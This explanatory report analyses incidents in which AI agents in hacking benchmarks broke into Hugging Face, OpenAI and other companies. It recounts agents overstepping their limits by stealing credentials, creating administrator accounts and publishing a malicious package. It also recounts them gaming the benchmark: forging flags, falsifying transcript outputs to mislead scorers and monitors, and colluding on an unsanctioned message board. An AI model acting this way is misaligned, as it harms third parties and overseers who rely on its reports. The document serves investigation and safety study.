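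Agents also obtained leaked credentials for an account on a file-storage platform, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They used the account to store attack code, stolen credentials and other data.

On July 10 an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on the company's site. It confirmed that the credentials allowed file uploads and posted them on the message board. The agent did not need to exploit a flaw in Hugging Face's software for this step.

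The agents then turned to Hugging Face's workers, the machines that process user-uploaded datasets. Early on Saturday, July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a worker to return credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. That afternoon, an agent exploited another flaw to run a command on a worker for the first time. Agents later ran code on 41 workers, using a public dataset on Hugging Face to send instructions and collect results.

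In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together). July 11 was the busiest day on the message board. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay based on different logs, also shows a spike in activity that day.

The agents' activity declined after that, partly because many of their runs ended early on July 12. METR doesn't know why so many stopped then. Hugging Face was also working to remove the intruders. The last action it recovered took place at 14:14 UTC on July 13.

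### Private data, source code and other services

In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the break-in as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models. The agents had collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code repositories, internal messaging and private company network. They connected the hijacked application on Modal to that network and used it to get past restrictions on Hugging Face's source code.

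The agents downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified one private repository, proposed a change to its code and set off the automated process that tests such changes. The proposal was a draft and never became part of Hugging Face's software. Hugging Face checked its published packages and the software images it runs, and found no tampering.

Much of the private data the agents took concerned benchmarks that test hacking. One agent downloaded a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, encrypted it and uploaded it to a public dataset in five parts. Another took a private 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account, and an agent later copied the file back into OpenAI's research environment through the repository.

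Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, gave a fuller account of the damage. According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. That is little for intruders with this much access, and it fits the view shared by OpenAI and Hugging Face that the agents were trying to pass the test. METR thinks they were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face believes they wanted the solutions.

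The figure of five depends on what Hugging Face could reconstruct. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, largely from logs that the agents had left on the hijacked Modal application, and matched them with Hugging Face's own records. They deciphered most but not all of the encrypted attack code. Hugging Face has also corrected its account of the attack's length, its description of the datasets and the role of third parties, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. ExploitGym's maintainers, for example, had no role in how OpenAI ran it.

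The internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, took part with its usual safeguards reduced. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated an attack that another agent had worked out and ran code on a different worker, but Hugging Face's access controls then stopped it from going much further. A second used credentials from the message board to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset, and a third copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The incident was therefore not the work of one unusual prototype alone, although it's unclear whether GPT-5.6 agents would have got as far without the other model's discoveries.

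On July 28 OpenAI reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. Agents used one account as a relay and another for storage. They only read data in the other two, and didn't use them in the attack on Hugging Face. They also used public screenshot tools, text-sharing sites and similar services without breaking into them.

### How the two companies found out

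Hugging Face, which uses language models to sort security alerts, was the first to notice the attack, through a combination of signals. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. It also changed its alert system so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response that weekend was slower than it wanted.

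On July 16 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company didn't know which model the agents used. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the company suspected the attack came from a developer's own test.

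The safeguards on commercial models had also hindered the investigation, blocking Hugging Face's requests to analyse thousands of real attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on July 20, described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

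OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. At the time, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, separately from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. From July 9, some agents tried to replace a trusted CyberGym software image in the repository with one they controlled, so that their target would run their code and they could pass the test. They planted the image, but OpenAI found no evidence that any target ran it. On July 13, agents stole the key that the repository used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running another unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to gain administrator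 access again.

OpenAI's alert came on July 19, but the agents kept going for several hours:

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity involving the repository's accounts |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's cloud storage for them |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a server that runs the repository |
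| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account on the repository |
| 17:34 | Agents capture a CyberGym flag by solving the task as intended |
| 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The first attempt to stop the runs came more than five and a half hours after the alert. By then the agents had administrator access to a research cluster. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

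The link to Hugging Face emerged on July 20. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the storage account and contacted the company so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack it had disclosed. It had also found the address of OpenAI's repository and the same storage account during its investigation.

OpenAI announced its involvement the next day, crediting its security team with discovering the "anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the July 19 activity internally, but that was six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to recognise that the two incidents were connected.

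On July 20 OpenAI's responders disabled 311 package collections that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also blocked ExploitGym from running and removed Artifactory from the research environment. By July 23 OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down every job involving the internal research model's family. Six days later they found one more version of a model from that family still running and shut it down.

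### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI now uses other models to monitor its agents' chains of thought and actions. It claims that this system, which it developed after the incident, would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" had it been running in July. OpenAI doesn't describe the test behind the claim or report how many false alarms the system produces. The company also used what it had learned about the incident to improve the monitors in its later review of training and test runs. If the present system benefited from that work, detecting this incident is weaker evidence that it would detect a new one. METR did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes.

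The claim is still plausible. Like the decryption of the BrowseComp answers, the break-in was a long process that left a lot for a monitor to find. An agent had reached the internet more than three days before the agents first obtained credentials from a Hugging Face worker, and the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One chain of thought from the takeover of the Modal application on July 9 reads, "Bingo arbitrary code execution in Modal sandbox!"

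Paging the security team would have prevented the break-in only if someone had then stopped the agents. On June 27, responders followed an alert to the message board but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

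## How the same agents tried to deceive the benchmark's scorer

METR believes that from the evening of July 9 until they attacked Hugging Face, the agents on the message board were mostly trying to make false passes on ExploitGym look genuine, and that the attack grew out of this effort. Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't solve as set, and they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them.

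### Tasks that may have no solution

Some flaws in ExploitGym can crash the program but cannot be turned into a working attack. The agent that started the main July message board spent hours before concluding that the flaw in its task could never yield the flag, because the program discarded the affected output without using it.

Wang and colleagues warned in May that agents might fail some tasks because nobody could exploit the flaw. They built the benchmark from public reports of real flaws. Many of these reports came from automated testing tools and show only that a flaw exists. Some of the Linux tasks have known working attacks, but there is no full set for the benchmark because the attacks are so hard to write. An attack that nobody has written can't leak into a model's training data, but without a full set the designers can't show that every task has a solution.

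The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. Across all the experiments in the May paper, agents solved 239 of the 898 tasks. By August, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, models had produced a correct answer for all but 198. That includes at least 461 tasks that no agent had solved in the May experiments, and some of the remaining 198 may be very difficult rather than impossible.

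METR gives a higher figure of about 30–40%, which it attributes to "the authors", apparently those of ExploitGym. That would be 269 to 359 tasks. Both figures can be right only if models found the correct flag on 71 to 161 impossible tasks without using the intended flaw. They may well have done so, because OpenAI hadn't implemented the benchmark's check on method. In May, Wang and colleagues counted the flags that agents captured as well as the passes that survived this check:

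| Model | Flags captured | Passes after the check | Score on flags alone | Score with the check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 25.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 7.2% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags by a route other than the intended one. Agents that did this had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby. In rarer cases, they decided the assigned flaw was unexploitable and looked for a new one. These attacks still take hacking skill, but leaving out the check for the intended route would have added 10 points to GPT-5.5's score and cut Mythos Preview's lead over it from 4.1 points to 1.8.

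The check seems to work well. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 runs. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. In both of its errors, the second judge accepted an attack that used the wrong flaw. Two of the researchers were from OpenAI, which makes it more surprising that the company ran the benchmark without the check.

The message board provides some evidence against the higher estimate of impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones, which make up 22% of the benchmark. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, and agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks. If 71 or more of those were also impossible, more of them would probably have come up, unless the agents didn't notice the problem or were satisfied with a flag they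 had captured some other way.

### What an honest agent could score

If OpenAI's 198 tasks are all impossible and the other 700 are not, an honest agent can score at most 700 ÷ 898, or 78%. If 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, the maximum is 60–70%. An agent that can forge flags can score 100% if nobody checks its method.

A tester should be suspicious of a score above the ceiling, but an agent can also cheat and score below it. If an agent solves 300 tasks honestly and forges the flags for another 200, it gets a plausible score of 56%, while its honest score is 33%. Deciding how to count a cheated run is easier when the task is impossible. The agent could not have passed honestly, so the tester can count the run as a failure or remove the task for every model.

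An impossible task also gives an agent more time to look for a cheat. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board if they had harder tasks or could reason for longer. These two effects are difficult to separate using run length, because an agent with an easy task may finish early. But OpenAI set the reasoning effort itself, and gave some agents far more than its products allow. If each setting had a similar mix of tasks, the extra effort probably contributed to the cheating.

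OpenAI's models rarely gave up, but in the May tests Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a flaw unexploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and passed only seven. Other models passed far more, so some of those judgements were probably wrong. ExploitGym gives no credit for recognising an impossible task, so a developer that wants a high score has an incentive to prefer a model that keeps trying.

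### The check that OpenAI wasn't running

In July the agents discovered they could predict ExploitGym's flags. They had a universal cheat within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's chief scientist and one of the three investigators. One agent suggested the method, and another later captured a real flag and confirmed that it matched the forged one. A forged flag is worse evidence of hacking ability than a flag captured through the wrong flaw, because the agent can forge it without breaking into the target.

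Since OpenAI checked only the flag, the agents could have submitted their forged flags and passed. But their instructions warned that they would fail if they used anything other than the intended flaw. They had also read about the judge in the ExploitGym paper, and expected it to look for the first place in the transcript where the flag appeared. Agents that had seen their forged flags called themselves "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags.

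The agents therefore tried to fake or alter the evidence. Some worked on replacing their targets with easier versions that they could attack through the intended flaw. Others tried to change their transcripts or interfere with the scorer. By July 13 they had not found a general way past the judge they imagined. They had built easier versions of many targets, but METR never saw them get the test to use one and thinks the plan may have had no chance of working.

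If the agents had known there was no judge, many would probably have submitted their forged flags and stopped. OpenAI might then have had a very high but worthless score, with no break-in to draw attention to it. Running the real check would have protected the score, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents already behaved as if the check existed.

It is unclear how many false passes OpenAI recorded. METR didn't carefully investigate the agents' final submissions, and many runs stopped unexpectedly on July 12, probably before the agents could submit anything.

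### How the message board worked

METR's copy of the board contained about 1.2 million entries. More than a million of these were pieces of about 5,900 files, which agents had split up because each entry could hold only a short text. METR also identified about 63,000 individual messages. Including a few thousand more that it couldn't classify, the total is over 70,000 messages and files.

The board began when one agent asked for help with its impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated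 with this coordinator.

The agents developed rules as they ran into problems. They named owners for shared resources and used "hold" and "veto" messages to stop one another from interfering. On July 13, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

These rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

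Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest. To learn about the scorer, they left programs running that would report to the board after they had submitted their answers, when the information could no longer help them. Others risked permanently losing access to their targets to test whether the system would replace them. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and sometimes put considerable pressure on those that were already "poisoned". One agent that still had a very large budget eventually agreed to end its run early, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

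This is hard to explain if each agent was trying only to raise its own score. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the internal research model, OpenAI found a sharp rise in serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents. The explanation is plausible, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

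METR thinks the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with a very long run. But it couldn't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Were they after the answers or the scorer?

OpenAI's account is that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR, which thinks they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, had a model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour for joining, on the morning of July 11. An agent could have several reasons:

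| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to classify each agent by a single main reason, the reason was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The categories also overlap, because a record of an earlier run could show an agent both how to solve a task and how the scorer had treated the attempt.

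The files the agents took don't settle the question, since an agent would want much the same benchmark data for either purpose, but the order of events favours METR's view. The agents could forge flags more than a day before they found the Hugging Face credentials, so they didn't need an answer key. They still lacked a convincing explanation of how they had obtained the flag. A genuine solution would have provided one, but many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

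OpenAI's description may still fit some of the agents, especially those that hoped somebody had found an attack they had missed. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's machines wanted to look for hidden records of earlier attempts at its task. It thought even failed attempts might contain new ideas.

Removing solutions from the internet would help against an agent that is looking for answers, but it would do little to stop one that already has the flag and is testing whether the scorer will accept it.

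### False outputs in the transcripts

The agents learned to falsify part of their own records. At first they could add false text to the output of a command. By July 11 they could make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found clear evidence of altered outputs in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%.

All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed one word returned a different word. METR expects the true number of cases to be somewhat higher, because its search missed at least one it knew about from elsewhere and because successful tampering would be hard to detect.

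OpenAI reported on the same day that none of the tampering it had observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". It doesn't specify which records it meant, so this may or may not contradict METR. METR's transcripts came from OpenAI, and METR guesses that a judge model, if OpenAI had used one, would have read transcripts like these. If that guess is right, the judge would have seen false outputs. If OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate record, both statements could be true.

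The two organisations may also mean different things by tampering. If an agent controls the part of the system that reports what a command returned, it can put a false report in the log without altering the log itself. METR found tampering of this kind, but no case in which an agent successfully changed or deleted an entry already in its transcript. Agents did edit log files inside their sandboxes, although they often realised that a scorer probably wouldn't use those copies.

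If OpenAI meant only that nobody edited its logs afterwards, it agrees with METR, but its assurance is weaker than it sounds because an unedited log can still mislead a monitor.

A careful reader of the full transcripts would still have had a good chance of noticing the deception, because the agents had to prepare each false output and the preparations were visible. METR also searched for attempts by the agents to manipulate their chains of thought and found none, even though a judge with the full transcript could have read the agents' plans there. METR isn't sure why the agents overlooked this.

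These findings apply only up to July 13. Agents gained much more access to OpenAI's infrastructure over the following six days, and METR can't rule out that some of them then altered earlier records.

### The agents that objected

METR counted 533 agents as active on the board when the attack on Hugging Face took off, and more than 90% of them joined it. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

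METR describes one agent that refused entirely. It saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets and decided to avoid what it called malicious activity. A second agent had a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to do so on ethical grounds, but kept using its stolen credentials.

The clearest objection came when an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using email credentials it had found in the hijacked application on Modal. It asked the board for consent, but another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The objector had the same name, 38148C, as the agent that had posted the Hugging Face credentials and worked out how to extract data with a malicious dataset. If they were the same agent, it objected to deceiving a person after helping to break into a company.

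No agent reported the attack to a human. METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting unwanted activity. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task, while others saw no way to contact anyone and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board instead.

These examples show that some agents could recognise a limit and keep to it. They don't reliably show how often agents refused to cheat, partly because METR selected its main set of transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board. An agent that solved its task honestly, or gave up without looking for a cheat, would usually not be in the set.

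### GPT-5.6 Sol as an investigator

METR estimates that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the period it studied, though most transcripts were missing small parts. To test how complete the record was, it took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for another six. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts had contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, and METR discovered the false outputs only after OpenAI provided the larger set.

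The analysis is less reliable than the data. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so three people could read only a tiny part of them in six days. METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR often had to rely on their judgement. It couldn't use the internal research model because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

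The Sol agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a competent human researcher would have avoided most of these errors given enough time, but couldn't have covered the same material in the time available.

Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agents it read about. The agent that proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, for example, had given it a harmless-sounding description, but the Sol agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. METR also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents colluding might encourage Sol to collude too.

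The report's counts of messages and files are fairly easy to check because they come largely from simple text searches. Its conclusions about motives depend much more on Sol's judgement. These include the finding that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about deceiving humans. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, which partly supports this finding. But a model that presents other agents too charitably is most likely to miss attempts to deceive humans. METR also searched the full set of transcripts for sophisticated attempts to evade security monitoring but didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis.

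## Tests left connected to the internet by mistake: Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google

Hacking tests built by Irregular, a company that checks new models for AI developers, ran in environments with live internet access, although Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models there was none. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used the connection to get into outside organisations' systems. They did not have to break through a barrier first, as OpenAI's agents did to reach Hugging Face.

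OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the check on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. They involved six of the 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

The search, which Anthropic had largely left to AI agents, missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

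Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is an average across many different tests, and four of the six runs came from the same test. It also doesn't measure how models behave once they are online. When AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in July, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

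### Why the connection was open

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company and didn't notice that it matched a real web domain. The instructions gave the model the name and the internal addresses where it should find its target. In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it targeted the real domain.

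The matching name would have been harmless in a sealed environment. Irregular describes the internet access as unintentional, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. But a source told Axios that the access was meant to make the tests realistic, and that Irregular and the developers hadn't fully agreed on procedures (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). If that is right, Irregular may have expected the connection, and the mistake was telling the models they had no internet access.

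Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot because they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. This explains why reading the logs didn't help, but not why nobody checked whether the machines could reach the internet, which doesn't require reading logs.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with the target's name

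Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a chat application run by a fictional company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name.

The model downloaded the email addresses of all the business's users, read private data, deleted an account and retrieved chat histories. Three other runs attacked the same business. In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact of its three incidents.

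Opus 4.7 identified the business as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the business had the right name and was reachable from the test network. Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. In 89% of cases it answered that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model always answered that it had none. In replays of key moments, it considered ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

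### Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package

In Mythos 5's test, a document for a fictional company's new developers included an instruction to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software is installed from, and wait for the company's simulated staff to run it. Anthropic thinks it's plausible that this was the intended solution, but isn't sure.

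The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the providers it tried required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a live database. The run timed out while the model was preparing another package.

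Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that someone outside Anthropic independently identified the package, apparently by early August, so this part of the story has some outside evidence behind it.

Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet wasn't real, because it didn't recognise the issuers of the security certificates, which were genuine, and took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When security scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise.

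### Two runs that lost their targets

The third model was an unreleased Anthropic research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Midway through the model's run, the target reached the 24-hour limit set by Irregular's test, and the test environment automatically shut it down. The model searched for the target and reached the public internet.

The agent used about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it could reach was real. It found genuine certificates, but because some replies seemed to arrive too fast, it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that nearby machines had been set up for other contestants. It tried to get into several and got into one company's system, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of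 scope and stopped.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by creating a network address conflict. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried seven more times. Between attempts, it found a way onto the internet and got into another organisation's machine, where it collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it ran out of budget.

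Both tasks had become impossible, like some in ExploitGym, and the agents again looked for another way to finish. Anthropic replayed the research model's run, adding an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working way to end the task would probably have prevented that break-in, and perhaps the January one too.

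### What OpenAI, Meta and Google have disclosed

The other three companies have published much less. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular reported an incident on July 29 in which a fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model got into the website through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular hasn't identified any effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI attributes the attack to the model mistaking the site for part of the simulation, but it doesn't name the model or publish any of its reasoning.

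In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said its model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. The statement doesn't describe the target or what the model did next. Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective.

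Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Here too, the fictional company in the test shared a real company's name. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July, saw no need to disclose them, and confirmed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

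Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*), and Sabin writes that it stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real. If so, it behaved better than Opus 4.7. But without transcripts or replays, outsiders can't tell how clear the signs were or whether Gemini would stop again.

### One incident or several?

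Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular treats all four developers' cases as a single issue. In its August post, Irregular traced the issue to one test scenario and argued that the disclosures up to then did not describe "materially separate incidents".

This conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents came from a different scenario. A matching company name could explain the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases, but the malicious package and the search for a missing target didn't involve a matching name. All the cases involved an open internet connection, which is a good reason to fix them together but not to treat them as a single incident.

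Irregular's post gives no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

There may nevertheless be fewer victims than incidents. Irregular says that different models attacked the same domain. At the business it attacked, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. The developers haven't named the organisations, so adding up their figures could count some victims twice.

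### A failure of the tests or of the models?

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means whether a model acts as its developers intend. There is a good case for this view. A sealed sandbox would have prevented every incident. Anthropic had told the models to attack a target, wrongly told them they had no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The models used an open connection and basic hacking techniques, pursued only the assigned task and didn't try to hide what they did.

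The isolation failure explains how the models reached real systems, but it explains less well what they did there. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, and Mythos 5 carried on after working out that its plan might be a real attack. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two alignment problems to the company's explanation: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic accepted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

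The best evidence comes from replays. Anthropic restarted each model partway through its transcript, sometimes after changing what the model could see, and measured how often it continued:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Replays in which it went ahead |
|---|---|---:|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice from the target's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
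| Opus 4.7 | Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real, such as genuine certificates | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the host is on the public internet | 0% |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Real company's name replaced with a fictional one | 100% |
| Research model | Its own reasoning made to begin by stating that the target is real | 0% |

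The percentages can't be compared between models, because the replays started at different points and measured different actions, but they do show what affected each model's behavior. More evidence that the target was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, which had already identified it as real. Evidence that it lacked permission made a large difference, and most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. Clear rules about scope would probably have prevented much of the damage in Opus 4.7's case.

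Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, it mentioned that the internet might be real in about 11% of replays. Adding signs that it was real raised this to 88%, but the model was just as likely to proceed. The explicit statement stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder to stay within scope stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

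Anthropic also found a possible cause in training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic released the other version because its employees found it more usable and the two had seemed about equally safe. It now considers removing those tasks from training a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

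Anthropic's July interpretation is therefore most convincing for the January incident, in which the model repeatedly tried to quit but a broken command kept it in the task, and least convincing for the package incident. A person hired to test a company's security would be expected to stop and ask before trying to buy a phone number with someone else's payment credentials, even if they had been told that the network was simulated.

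### What the false statement changed

A false statement about the environment can mislead even a model that weighs evidence properly. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that its internet is simulated, and it then sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should put the chance that the internet is real at 17%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength should raise that to 80%, and a third to 99%.

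So the statement could excuse a mistake early in a run but is a poor excuse after hundreds of actions. The calculation favors the critics by treating clues about a simulation as independent. They aren't, because a designer who fakes one certificate can fake them all, and hacking tests often include realistic details on purpose.

Anthropic showed the outputs from Mythos 5's run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted only three outputs, about 1%, that way. Anthropic treats the gap as a sign of bias. But the prompt may explain some of the gap, because the fresh copies didn't see the earlier context in which Anthropic had told the model it was offline.

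Other results are harder to attribute to the prompt. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described them as private, compared with 13% otherwise. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% instead of stopping when asked why it was going ahead anyway. A 5% chance of attacking a real target is a good reason to check first, but the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Tools for reading the model's internal activity found weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive.

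The false statement can't be the whole explanation, because all four models received it but reacted differently. Mythos 5 and the research model concluded that the internet was simulated. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real, and the early Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated. Those two assumed that anything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic hasn't published a replay without the false statement, which would be the most direct way to measure its effect.

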